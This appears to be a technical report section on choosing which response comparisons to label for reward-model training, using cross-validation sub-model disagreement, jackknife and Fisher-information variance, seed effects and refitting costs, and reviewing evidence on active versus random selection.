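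The factor doesn't affect how candidates rank as long as K stays the same, because it multiplies every candidate's spread equally. It matters for any rule that uses the spread as an absolute number. Suppose sub-models from five folds predict an average reward difference of 0.4 with a spread of 0.02. The jackknife variance is 0.08, which gives a standard deviation of 0.28 and a plausible range, two standard deviations either side of the average, from −0.17 to 0.97. That range includes zero, so by Zhao and Jun's criterion the comparison is still worth labelling. Using the spread itself as the variance would give a standard deviation of 0.14 and a range from 0.12 to 0.68, which would make the better response seem settled.

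The same problem arises when an acquisition score adds the spread to another term, as UP-SMART does with distance. Going from five folds to ten cuts the typical spread by more than half, from a quarter of the jackknife variance to a ninth, but leaves the distances unchanged. Distance would then count for more than twice as much relative to the spread, unless the developer lowered its weight.

### What removing one comparison does

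The leave-one-out disagreement of a reward model with fixed features and a trainable final layer can be calculated almost exactly without refitting. For example, a model might have a single weight w, attached to whether a response cites a source. In each of 100 comparisons, only response A cites one, and people choose A 70 times. The best fit makes sigmoid(w) equal to 0.7, so w is 0.847. Removing a comparison in which the person chose A lowers w by 0.0144, and removing one in which they chose B raises it by 0.0339, so the less expected choice has more influence on the fit. The jackknife variance, calculated from the squares of all 100 changes, is 0.048.

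The general formula needs some notation. Let φ_i be the list of differences between the features of the two responses in training comparison i, p_i the predicted probability that the person chooses A, and y_i the actual choice, 1 for A and 0 for B. The comparison pulls on the weights with a force, or gradient, of

g_i = (p_i − y_i) φ_i.

At the best fit these forces cancel out. The curvature matrix

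H = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i) φ_i φ_i'

describes how strongly the whole dataset resists a change in the weights. (The prime turns a column of numbers into a row.) Removing comparison i removes its pull, so the weights move by approximately H⁻¹ g_i. For a new comparison with feature differences φ, the predicted reward difference changes by φ' H⁻¹ g_i. The average change is zero, because the forces cancel. The sum of the squared changes is therefore approximately the jackknife variance:

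φ' H⁻¹ (Σ_i g_i g_i') H⁻¹ φ.

In the example, H is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21. The forces are −0.3 for the 70 choices of A and 0.7 for the 30 choices of B, so the approximate changes in w are −0.0143 and 0.0333, close to the real ones. The squared forces also add up to 21, so the formula gives 21/21² = 0.048.

It is no accident that the two 21s match. If the model's probabilities are correct, (p_i − y_i)² is p_i(1 − p_i) on average, so the matrix in the middle is approximately H. One H then cancels, and the variance becomes

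φ' H⁻¹ φ.

This is the standard variance from Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's weights. Liu and colleagues' statistical survey gives the information from one comparison as p(1 − p) φφ', which equals its contribution to H, and uses the inverse of the information as the variance of the fitted weights. So when the model is correct, leave-one-out disagreement estimates a variance statisticians already know how to calculate. It is large for comparisons that involve combinations of features with little training data.

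The cross-validation version has an advantage when the model is wrong, because the matrix in the middle of the longer formula contains the actual errors. Like kriging variance, φ' H⁻¹ φ depends on the choices people made only through the fitted model. Suppose the model gives a 95% chance that people will choose A in comparisons of a certain kind, but 30% choose B. The squared errors average 0.27, while p(1 − p) is 0.05. The longer formula therefore gives these comparisons nearly six times the weight, which raises the estimated variance for new comparisons that depend on the same features.

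Neither formula fully determines where a label would be most useful. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) show that for a choice between two options, with plenty of data, epistemic uncertainty is approximately the variance of the predicted probability p divided by 2p(1 − p). This is approximately p(1 − p)/2 times the variance of the predicted reward difference. If two comparisons both have a reward-difference variance of 0.09, but one has a predicted difference of 0 and the other 3, the second has less than a fifth of the epistemic uncertainty, because people will almost certainly choose the response the model predicts.

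The formulas also require a smooth model with one best fit. Logistic regression on fixed features usually meets this condition, but a deep network doesn't. Even in a linear model, if a feature never differs between the two responses in any training comparison, no g_i contains it, so leaving out data can't reveal uncertainty about its weight.

### Data and random seeds

Training a neural network usually involves random starting weights and a random order of examples, both set by a random seed, so two runs with different seeds produce different models from the same data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call this variation procedural uncertainty and note that it would remain even with unlimited data. Data uncertainty is the variation that comes from training on one particular dataset rather than another. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) makes the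 same division and expresses the total variance as the sum of the two parts.

The sub-models of cross-validation normally differ in both data and seed. The data part of their spread is small because they share most of their data. They don't share seeds, so there is no similar reduction in the seed part. If the two effects are independent, the expected spread is

jackknife variance/(K − 1) + seed variance × (K − 1)/K.

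Suppose the jackknife variance due to data alone is 0.09 and the variance between seeds is 0.04. With K = 10, the data contribute 0.09/9 = 0.010 and the seeds 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. Data account for more than two thirds of the real uncertainty in this example but only about a fifth of the spread. Using more folds makes the imbalance worse:

| Folds | Data part | Seed part | Share of spread due to data |
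|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 2% |

The jackknife factor doesn't help, because it also multiplies the part of the spread that comes from the seeds. With ten folds, it would turn the spread of 0.046 into 0.414, more than four times the true data variance. If the seed variance differs between candidates, it also mostly determines their ranking.

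A developer can reduce the effect of random seeds by training each sub-model several times with different seeds and averaging its predictions. Five seeds per fold would cut the part due to seeds from 0.036 to about 0.007 and raise the share due to data to 58%, but this takes 50 training runs. Using the same seed for every sub-model needs no extra runs, but it may not remove the effect in a deep network, because leaving out a fold changes the training batches and small early differences can grow. Training only a linear final layer avoids the problem if training continues until the layer reaches its single best fit.

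Seed variation can help reveal features that the training data doesn't cover. If no training comparison involves a certain feature, ordinary training leaves its weight at the random starting value. Models with different seeds will then disagree about a response with that feature, while sub-models that start from the same weights won't. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses this kind of variation deliberately. It penalises each ensemble member during training for moving away from its own random starting weights, which stops the members from converging on one solution. The penalty fades as labels accumulate. But the amount of disagreement depends partly on how widely the developer scatters the starting weights.

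How much data and seeds each contribute to the spread has to be measured. Jain and Bates made several resampled versions of each training set and trained a group of networks with different seeds on every version. Across their classification tasks, seeds contributed more to epistemic uncertainty than data did. They resampled by giving each example a random weight, because they suspected that networks do better when they see every example at least a little. Cross-validation removes examples completely, so its data effects could be larger. But they estimated the effect of drawing a new full-size dataset, and in cross-validation the overlap between folds reduces that effect. Even if data and seeds contributed equally by their measure, data would account for only about a quarter of the plain spread with five folds.

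### How far reward models with the same data disagree

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. To save computation, they first trained one model, based on Google's Gemma 2B, then froze everything except the final layer and trained ten versions of that layer in parallel. On four parts of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, they measured the variance of the ten scores for the preferred response and of the difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses. Scores ranged from 1 to 20.

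| Test set | Variance of difference, mean (median) | Variance of score, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.37 (1.38) | 4.22 (3.81) |
| Safety | 1.56 (0.85) | 5.56 (5.14) |
| Chat-hard | 0.80 (0.24) | 4.95 (4.53) |
| Reasoning | 0.09 (0.01) | 4.71 (4.44) |

Much of the sub-models' disagreement about scores is meaningless, because only the differences between scores affect a reward model's predictions. The variance of the scores is slightly higher for the reasoning questions than for the chat questions, but the variance of the differences is about 26 times as high for chat as for reasoning. Anyone selecting comparisons by spread should therefore calculate it from score differences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* handles the problem during training, with a penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero.

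Banerjee and colleagues trained the ten layers on identical data, so all the variation in the table comes from training. They trained for only half a pass through the data, and much of the disagreement probably reflects unfinished training. With this much data, a linear layer on frozen features should have a single best fit, and fully trained versions would converge on it. The table may therefore show more variation than a careful developer would see.

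*ActiveUltraFeedback* trained larger parts of an eight-billion-parameter model and compared the results on RewardBench 2, a later version of the test. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.011 over five seeds and 0.004 over five runs with the same seed. The variation that remained with a fixed seed came from the hardware, which can add numbers in a different order on each run and round them differently. On the part of the test about equally good answers, the standard deviation was 0.072 with different seeds and 0.008 with the same one. Fixing the seed therefore removes most of the randomness when the data stay the same. These figures describe average scores over many questions, and models with similar averages can still disagree about individual comparisons.

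Neither project retrained its models on different subsets of the data, so neither shows how much of a fold ensemble's spread would come from the data. A variance estimated from a few models is also imprecise. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, the estimate's standard error is about 71% of the true variance with five models and 47% with ten. In a simulation, Banerjee and colleagues used estimated variances to make a language model's training more cautious where rewards were uncertain. Training made the model worse 0.8% of the time with exact variances, 1.3% with variances estimated from ten reward models, 2.3% with five and 5.2% with three. Training that ignored uncertainty made the model worse 3.4% of the time, less often than training with variances estimated from three models.

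### Folds against seeds in medical imaging

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from medicine. The popular program nnU-Net trains neural networks to outline organs and tumours in scans. By default it trains five networks by cross-validation, so researchers often reuse them to estimate uncertainty. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten of which used cross-validation ensembles. Seven of those ten called them deep ensembles, a term for models trained on the same data with different seeds.

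They then compared the two on three datasets in which several people had outlined each image. GoldAtlas has 19 MRI scans of the pelvis, CURVAS has 89 abdominal CT scans, and RIGA has 749 photographs of the retina. Each network in the fold ensemble trained on 80% of the training data, and each network in the deep ensemble trained on all of it. Everything else was the same, including the number of training rounds. Both ensembles had five members. The results, multiplied by 100, were as follows, with the fold ensemble first in each pair:

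| Measure | GoldAtlas | CURVAS | RIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the outline (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Calibration error near boundaries (lower is better) | 7.1 / 6.4 | 6.8 / 6.4 | 21.5 / 20.6 |
| Failure-detection error (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |
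| Correlation with human disagreement (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |
| Distance from the range of human outlines (lower is better) | 16.2 / 16.8 | 8.8 / 9.2 | 8.2 / 8.6 |

Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If an ensemble is 90% confident about a group of pixels, it should be correct on 90% of them. The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, by statistically significant margins. To test failure detection, Kirscher and colleagues ranked the images by how much the five networks disagreed and checked whether those with the worst outlines ranked highest. The deep ensembles did slightly better each time, but never by a statistically significant margin. The fold ensembles matched disagreement among the human raters more closely on CURVAS and RIGA. On images from other hospitals or with unusual anatomy, neither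 type of ensemble was consistently better.

Kirscher and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for calibration and failure detection, and fold ensembles for showing where people disagree. The members of their deep ensemble all trained on the same data, and each had 25% more of it than a member of the fold ensemble, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference explains the calibration result. Training five seeds on the same 80% of the data would have shown which mattered.

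The failure-detection result is the most relevant to choosing which cases to label, because it tests whether disagreement ranks cases by error. It suggests that, at least for this purpose, a developer who already has the five sub-models would lose little by using them. Calibration depends on the averaged prediction and matters more for setting absolute thresholds. The closer match to human disagreement could be a disadvantage, since more labels won't settle a real difference of opinion.

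The warning about mixing the effects of data and seeds also applies to reward models, but the sizes of those effects may differ. Removing a fifth of 19 scans could eliminate the only example of a rare anatomy, whereas removing a fifth of 10,000 comparisons usually leaves similar ones behind. The imaging networks started from random weights, while reward models start from the same pretrained language model and often differ at first only in the final layer. Both differences should make reward models agree more, so it isn't obvious whether data or seeds would cause more of the remaining disagreement. Disagreement on a scan can also be averaged over many thousands of pixels, while a comparison has only one reward difference, so five sub-models would probably rank comparisons by disagreement less reliably than they rank scans. A developer could train several seeds on each fold and several on the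 full dataset, then test which kind of disagreement better predicts errors on comparisons that none of the models has seen.

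## How would the method be applied to a reward model?

The method proposed below combines published parts, but the combination is untested. The folds, the spread and the distance rules come from the engineering work. Research on reward models provides ways to refit them with little compute, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* provides a loop of choosing comparisons, labelling them and updating the model.

```
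assign each labelled comparison to one of K folds, related ones together
repeat until the labelling budget runs out:
    for k = 1 ... K:
        train sub-model k on every fold except fold k
    for each unlabelled comparison (prompt x, responses a and b):
        for k = 1 ... K:
            p[k] = sigmoid(reward_k(x, a) - reward_k(x, b))
        acquisition score = weighted variance of p[1], ..., p[K]
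    pick a batch with high scores and no near-duplicates
    add some comparisons chosen at random
    have people label the batch, then assign it to the folds
train the master model on all the labelled comparisons
```

### Folds and the pool

Five folds are a reasonable default. Each sub-model then trains on 80% of the labels, so it resembles the master model fairly closely. With more folds, training takes more compute and, in a deep network, random seeds cause a larger share of the spread in the sub-models' predictions.

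Sub-model 3 must never train on fold 3. If the team reshuffles the folds every round but continues training from the previous round's weights, each sub-model will already have trained on some of the comparisons now held out from it. Keeping each comparison in the same fold prevents this and still lets the team continue from the previous weights. A team that retrains from scratch every round can reshuffle the folds.

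Only the random comparisons are a fair sample for measuring accuracy, because the team picked the rest of the batch for being difficult.

The unlabelled pool needs prompts like those the language model will face, with several responses to each. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used 30 open models, from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, to write 30 responses per prompt. Thirty responses make 435 pairs, but each sub-model only has to score the 30 responses, because its prediction for a pair comes from the difference between two scores. Fewer models may be enough. The five largest and five smallest together did about as well as all 30, while the 15 largest alone did much worse, so variety among the models seems to matter more than their size.

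*ActiveUltraFeedback* picks one pair for every prompt and labels all of those pairs. The procedure above would also rank prompts against each other and skip those on which the sub-models agree. That could save more labels, but it is less tested, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* leaves it to future work.

### Prompt offsets

Raw scores are a poor basis for measuring disagreement, because sub-models can give different scores and still predict the same preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding any constant to all of a sub-model's scores for a prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so subtracting each sub-model's overall average doesn't remove it.

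Suppose one sub-model scores two responses 5.0 and 4.8, and another scores them −3.0 and −3.2. Both sub-models agree that the first response is better by 0.2, so the variance of the difference is zero, even though the variance of the first response's score is 16.

A team that wants to estimate uncertainty for single responses needs a centring penalty like the one in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For comparisons, subtracting one response's score from the other's within each sub-model removes that sub-model's offset exactly.

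The team has to subtract one response's score from the other's within each sub-model, then calculate the variance of those differences across sub-models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* calculates a plausible range for each response, then subtracts the bottom of one range from the top of the other. This exaggerates the uncertainty when a sub-model's errors on the two responses tend to be in the same direction. On the reasoning questions that Banerjee and colleagues used, the typical standard deviation was about 2.2 for scores but only 0.3 for score differences. If both responses' scores vary equally, separate ranges of one standard deviation would let the difference lie up to 4.3 from its average, compared with 0.3 if the team subtracts first. Banerjee and colleagues trained without a centring penalty, so the exaggeration in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is probably much smaller.

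### Rewards or probabilities

The team can measure spread on the reward differences themselves or on the probabilities they imply, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Take two pairs of responses and five sub-models:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward differences | 0.2, −0.4, 0.6, −0.1, 0.7 | 2.0, 2.9, 1.6, 3.1, 2.4 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.172 | 0.308 |
| Probability that a person prefers the first response | 0.55, 0.40, 0.65, 0.48, 0.67 | 0.88, 0.95, 0.83, 0.96, 0.92 |
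| Variance of the probabilities | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Variance of the predicted choices | 0.24 | 0 |

The sub-models disagree more about pair B in reward units, but they all predict that people will prefer its first response, so a label would probably just confirm this. On pair A, they split three to two over which response people will prefer. Pair A shows more disagreement when it is measured in probabilities, because the sigmoid is steep around zero and nearly flat further out. A change of 0.1 in the reward moves the probability by about 2.5 percentage points near pair A's average difference, but by less than one point near pair B's.

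Probabilities are therefore the better unit for deciding which comparisons to label. The variance of the predicted choices is an even simpler measure, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes it as the most common uncertainty-based rule. But with five sub-models, this variance can only be 0, 0.16 or 0.24, so thousands of candidates would tie.

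Probability variance favours pairs near 50%, including some on which people disagree. Jain and Bates's formula for epistemic uncertainty partly corrects for this by dividing the variance by 2p(1 − p), where p is the average probability. Pair A then scores about 0.021 and pair B about 0.013. Pair A still ranks first, but the ratio of its score to pair B's falls from nearly five to about 1.6. A team shouldn't rely much on the order of pairs whose scores are this close.

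### Adapting the UP weights

The UP weights reduce a sub-model's influence near the data it didn't see, so they need a distance between comparisons. Text has no natural distance, but a language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, the list of numbers from which a reward model calculates its score. The team can represent each comparison by φ, the difference between the embeddings of its two responses, and measure the distance between these differences. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of φ without changing the comparison, so the distance should be the smaller of ‖φ_i − φ_j‖ and ‖φ_i + φ_j‖.

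De Lozzo's K-fold weights can hand nearly all the weight to one sub-model when the folds are large. Using only the nearest comparison in each fold avoids this. If d_k is the distance from the candidate to the nearest comparison in fold k, the weight of sub-model k could be

w_k = [1 − exp(−d_k² / ρ²)] / Σ_j [1 − exp(−d_j² / ρ²)].

Ben Salem and colleagues set ρ to the largest nearest-neighbour distance. A single outlier among thousands of comparisons could determine that value, so the median would be safer.

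Suppose ρ is 0.3 and pair A has a near-copy in fold 2, at distance 0.1. The nearest comparisons in folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 are at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Sub-model 2, which was trained without the near-copy, gets a weight of 0.03, and the others get between 0.22 and 0.26. Sub-model 2 also gave the second response the highest probability of the five. The weighting therefore lowers the variance of the probabilities from 0.010 to 0.007, because part of the disagreement came from sub-model 2 lacking the near-copy, which the master model was trained on.

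In a large dataset with random folds, the five distances will often be similar, so the weights will all be close to 0.2. The weights matter more when the team keeps related comparisons in the same fold, since one fold may then hold all of a candidate's neighbours. The embeddings may also mostly reflect topic, so two comparisons about tax law can be close together even though one depends on accuracy and the other on tone. Equal weights are the sensible starting point, and the team can check on held-out comparisons whether distance-based weights improve error prediction.

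### Accuracy everywhere or accuracy at the top

A reward model that will filter a dataset has to be accurate on good and bad responses alike. For this aim, UP-SMART carries over almost directly:

Σ_k w_k (p_k − p̄)² + δ × (distance to the nearest labelled comparison),

where p̄ is the weighted average probability. The distance term covers cases where the sub-models agree by accident. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so δ has to be small enough that distance doesn't swamp it.

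Under this score, a comparison between two terrible answers counts as much as one between two excellent ones. InfoMax, one of the rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also ignores how good or bad the responses look. It picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities, and it chose disproportionately from smaller, older models, whose erratic answers were hard to predict. An AI judge gave its selections an average of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for random pairs. A capable language model would seldom write such answers, so a reward model used to train one gains little from judging them precisely.

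Training moves the language model towards responses with high scores. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a formula for the ideal result in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(reward/τ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With τ = 0.5, overrating a response by one point makes it about seven times as likely relative to the alternatives. The same error has almost no effect if the response still scores far below the rest.

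For accuracy at the top, a team could adapt the expected improvement from UP-EGO. Let b be the master model's favourite among the responses to a prompt. The score for another response a is

Σ_k w_k max(r_k(a) − r_k(b), 0),

where r_k is sub-model k's reward. It measures how much better than the favourite a might be. A person then compares a with b. Reward units make sense for this aim because the size of a possible improvement matters, and the subtraction still removes the offsets.

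Suppose the five sub-models score one response at −0.8, 0.5, −0.3, 1.1 and −0.5 relative to the favourite. With equal weights, its expected improvement is (0.5 + 1.1)/5 = 0.32. A second response scores −3, −1, −5, −2 and −4. The variance of its differences is 2.0, about four times as large, but its expected improvement is zero because every sub-model scores it below the favourite. If a few misleading comparisons make the master model overrate its favourite, the sub-model trained without them may rank another response higher, and the score will then select those two responses for a person to compare.

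The proof that UP-EGO finds the optimum doesn't apply to this adaptation. An engineer knows the best output so far from a simulation, but nobody observes a reward, so the favourite's own score is uncertain too. Looking only at strong responses can also produce less useful training data. Double Thompson sampling, which *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested, draws a plausible score for each response at random, picks the response with the highest, then repeats the draw to find a second response. The preferred responses in its pairs averaged 4.86 out of 5 and the rejected ones 4.58, and a reward model trained on such pairs did worse than one trained on random pairs. A team could hedge by using each of the two scores to choose part of each batch.

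### Choosing a batch

*ActiveUltraFeedback* updates its model after every 64 prompts, or about 950 times for its main set of roughly 61,000. It can do this because a language model supplies the labels. A human vendor that delivers weekly for six weeks allows only six rounds, so 10,000 comparisons would come in batches of about 1,700. If the team took the 1,700 comparisons with the highest disagreement, many could be versions of the same question.

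The simplest remedy is to go down the ranking and skip any comparison too close to one already in the batch, much as CV-BASHES does with simulations. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) mentions another option, the coreset, which is a small subset chosen so that every item in the pool is close to one in the subset. Choosing a coreset doesn't take disagreement into account, so the team would first narrow the pool to, say, the 10,000 comparisons with the highest scores.

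Zhao and Jun describe recent work that uses the statistics of experimental design. A D-optimal design is the set of comparisons that most reduces the overall uncertainty in the model's weights, and a G-optimal design is the set that most reduces the largest variance of any prediction. Both suit a linear final layer, because the reduction from a label depends on the comparison's features and predicted probability but not on which response the person picks. The team can therefore add a comparison to the batch, update the variances as though that comparison were already labeled, and choose the next one.

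If a comparison's reward difference has variance v and its predicted probability is p, labelling it reduces the variance to

v / (1 + p(1 − p)v).

With p = 0.5 and v = 4, the first label cuts the variance from 4 to 2.0, and labelling a duplicate then cuts it only to 1.33. With v = 0.4, the first label cuts the variance to 0.364 and the duplicate cuts it to 0.333, which is nearly as large a reduction. An engineer learns nothing by repeating a deterministic simulation, but a second human judgement can be almost as useful as the first when each carries little information. A team should therefore avoid duplicates most strictly where the reward model's uncertainty is greatest.

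### What refitting costs

Retraining the whole network is the most faithful option, but it takes the most computation. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours on four A40 graphics processors to train their whole two-billion-parameter model once on about 50,000 comparisons. Training five sub-models on 80% of the data each would take about 204 hours on the same machine. That is more than a week, so the next delivery of labels would arrive before the sub-models were ready. Five such machines could train them in parallel in 41 hours. Storage is less of a problem, at 9.34 GB per model. But memory soon runs out with larger models, and Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, point out that holding even five in memory at once is often impossible.

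Wang and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. If the thin matrices have a width of 8, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024), an adapter for the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model has 3,407,872 trainable weights, about 0.05% of the total. Five sub-models can share one copy of the network and differ only in their adapters.

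Adapters save memory more than training time. For a 16-member ensemble, *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports using about one-fourteenth as many parameters as separate models and making predictions over five times faster, but taking a similar time to train. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, tested adapters only on models of up to four billion parameters because of the computing required.

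A team would also need to change published adapter ensembles before using them for cross-validation. Zhai and colleagues trained five adapters together on the ensemble's average reward, so every adapter learned from every comparison. They found the adapters too similar and added a term that pushes them apart. Fold sub-models must train separately and without such a term, which would create disagreement unrelated to the missing data.

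Training only a final layer, or head, takes far less compute. Each of the ten linear heads in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment had 2,048 weights, for a total of 20,480. Training them took 7 hours, but for half as many steps as the full model, so the saving per step was closer to fourfold than sevenfold. Most of that time probably went on running the frozen network, which a team can run once and store the results. Storing two embeddings of 2,048 numbers for each of 50,000 comparisons takes about 0.8 GB, and fitting a linear head to them should then take seconds or minutes.

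The frozen network must not have learned from the left-out folds. Banerjee and colleagues first trained theirs on the whole dataset, which was fine for measuring the effect of seeds. With folds, a network trained that way would pass information about the left-out comparisons to every head, and the spread would be too small. A team could instead start from a public reward model, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* did with a four-billion-parameter model from Skywork, provided it hadn't been trained on the same comparisons.

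Starting from a reward model also seems to work better. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen network did much better on Skywork's reward models, trained on about 26 million comparisons, than on general-purpose language models, where they did worse than adapters. If the team plans to deploy a fully trained reward model, it should check that the heads are nearly as accurate as that model, because otherwise it would be choosing labels to fix the weaknesses of a different model.

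With a linear head, the team can avoid refitting altogether. Leave-one-out cross-validation on 50,000 comparisons would take almost 300 years at 51 hours per refit. The approximation based on the curvature matrix H requires inverting only one 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which takes a modern computer about a second.

The same idea works for whole folds, but leaving out a fifth of the data means the remaining data constrain the weights less. To correct for this, the team should first subtract the fold's contribution from H. The change in the weights is then approximately (H − H_k)⁻¹ Σ g_i, where H_k is fold k's part of H, g_i is the pull of comparison i on the weights, and the sum covers that fold. In the earlier single-weight model, fitted to 70 choices of A and 30 of B, removing a fold with ten of each and refitting exactly raises the weight by 0.251. The formula gives 0.238 with the correction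 and 0.190 without it.

*RewardUQ* includes a related method, a Bayesian linear head, whose uncertainty for a response with embedding z is the square root of z' H⁻¹ z. A team that copies it should replace z with φ, which gives the uncertainty of the reward difference, free of prompt offsets. The team should also restore the p(1 − p) weights in H, which *RewardUQ* drops to make updates faster. Without them, the uncertainty depends only on which comparisons people have judged, not on what they chose, so the method loses the main advantage of cross-validation over kriging variance. When labels arrive weekly, recalculating H with its weights takes very little computation.

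### What "model-agnostic" buys

Ben Salem and colleagues designed the UP distribution to work with any type of surrogate, since it needs only the sub-models' predictions. The reward model can therefore be any predictor that the team can refit. It could be a set of decision trees, or a commercial model that the team trains by uploading comparisons but whose weights it can't see. It could also be a language model that judges responses after reading labelled examples in its prompt. Refitting that model means removing a fifth of the examples. If the team needs distances, it can compute them from a different model's embeddings.

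The method requires at least K training runs per round, plus K predictions for every response in the pool. A team using a commercial interface can't apply the formulas that take less compute, because they require the model's internal features. The team may also be unable to fix the random seed, so it can't easily tell how much of the spread comes from leaving out data. If the interface returns only the preferred response, without a probability, five sub-models can produce just three levels of disagreement.

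If a team has access to its reward model's embeddings and is satisfied with a linear head, it gains little from this generality, because the formulas produce nearly the same ranking with a fraction of the computation.

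## Does labelling where models disagree beat labelling at random?

No published study has tested fold sub-models on a language reward model, so the evidence comes from related ensembles. A fair test trains the same model on two sets of labels of equal size, one chosen where an ensemble disagrees and one chosen at random. Experiments close to this design have given mixed results. Choosing labels by disagreement has usually helped in simulated control tasks. On language, it has made little measurable difference to reward model accuracy, and in one large experiment it produced worse language models than random choice did. The clearest success on language used disagreement to decide which prompts needed an outside label and let the ensemble label the rest.

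### Gains in simulated control

Christiano and co-authors (2017) trained reward models for simulated robots and Atari games, and requested human comparisons where an ensemble disagreed. Gleave and Irving (2022) report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that this reduced the number of comparisons needed in about three quarters of the tasks, but the results varied a lot between tasks.

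*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* returned to simulated control with 12 tasks, including running robots, a hand twirling a pen and navigation through mazes. The reward models were small networks with two layers of 64 units, and each learned from only 60 chosen comparisons. A program calculated the true reward of each movement and drew the label from the Bradley-Terry probability, so labels sometimes favoured the worse movement. The experiment tested five ways of representing a model's uncertainty, including an ensemble of five networks, each with both active and random selection.

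Whether active selection helped depended on the acquisition score. With information gain, all five methods did at least as well as they did with random selection. With disagreement, measured as the variance of the predicted choices, or with the entropy of the average prediction, at least one method did worse than random. Information gain is

H(p̄) − average of H(p_k), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

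Here p_k is model k's probability that the annotator will choose the first option, and p̄ is the average over the models. The entropy H is largest, at 0.69, when p is 50%. The first term is therefore high whenever the average prediction is near 50%, for whatever reason. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that the models already have individually. Three sets of predictions show how the scores differ:

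| Predictions of five models | Entropy of the average | Variance of predicted choices | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 (all tied) | 0 |
| 0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.24, whichever way the tie goes | 0.29 |

The models in the second row agree almost exactly that the choice is a toss-up, yet the variance of their predicted choices is as high as it can be with five models. Only information gain distinguishes the third row, where the models make confident, contradictory predictions. A fold ensemble can also use information gain, because the score needs only the sub-models' probabilities. Jain and Bates's formula approximates information gain.

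These gains came from small networks, a few dozen labels and an annotator with one fixed reward function. None of the five methods predicted choices well when the labels came from crowdworkers. The researchers attribute this to differences between the annotators, which a single reward function can't represent.

### No gain on human comparisons of summaries

Gleave and Irving ran the experiment closest to cross-validation. They built an ensemble from a language model with 417 million parameters, giving each member a new final layer with random weights and training the whole network. Each member trained on about half of the comparisons, chosen independently at random and given double weight, so any two members had about half of their training data in common. With five-fold cross-validation, two sub-models have three quarters of their training data in common, so they would probably disagree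 less.

The labels came from people who had compared machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. The dataset held 92,858 training comparisons, and each label was hidden until the program selected its comparison. For each selection, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one on which the members' predicted probabilities had the highest variance. This variance is the measure of spread proposed earlier for fold sub-models, with equal weights. The program repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving also tried picking the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, and a form of Thompson sampling that picks a member at random and follows its highest predicted reward. Over five seeds, none of the three methods produced significantly more accurate models than random selection, either on Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles, which the models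 hadn't trained on.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving checked whether the spread was high where the ensemble was wrong. The correct probability for a human choice is unknown, so they trained a model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew new labels from those predictions, trained ensembles on a subset, and calculated the rank correlation between spread and error, where 1 means both put the comparisons in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached 0.36 with 42. They conclude poor uncertainty estimates largely explain the failure, and suspect the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

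They also built ensembles whose members all trained on the same data and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer. The spread of these ensembles tracked error slightly less well, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at any of the three model sizes. Leaving out half the data therefore added little to the disagreement that random seeds already provided. This is discouraging for cross-validation, which leaves out less data.

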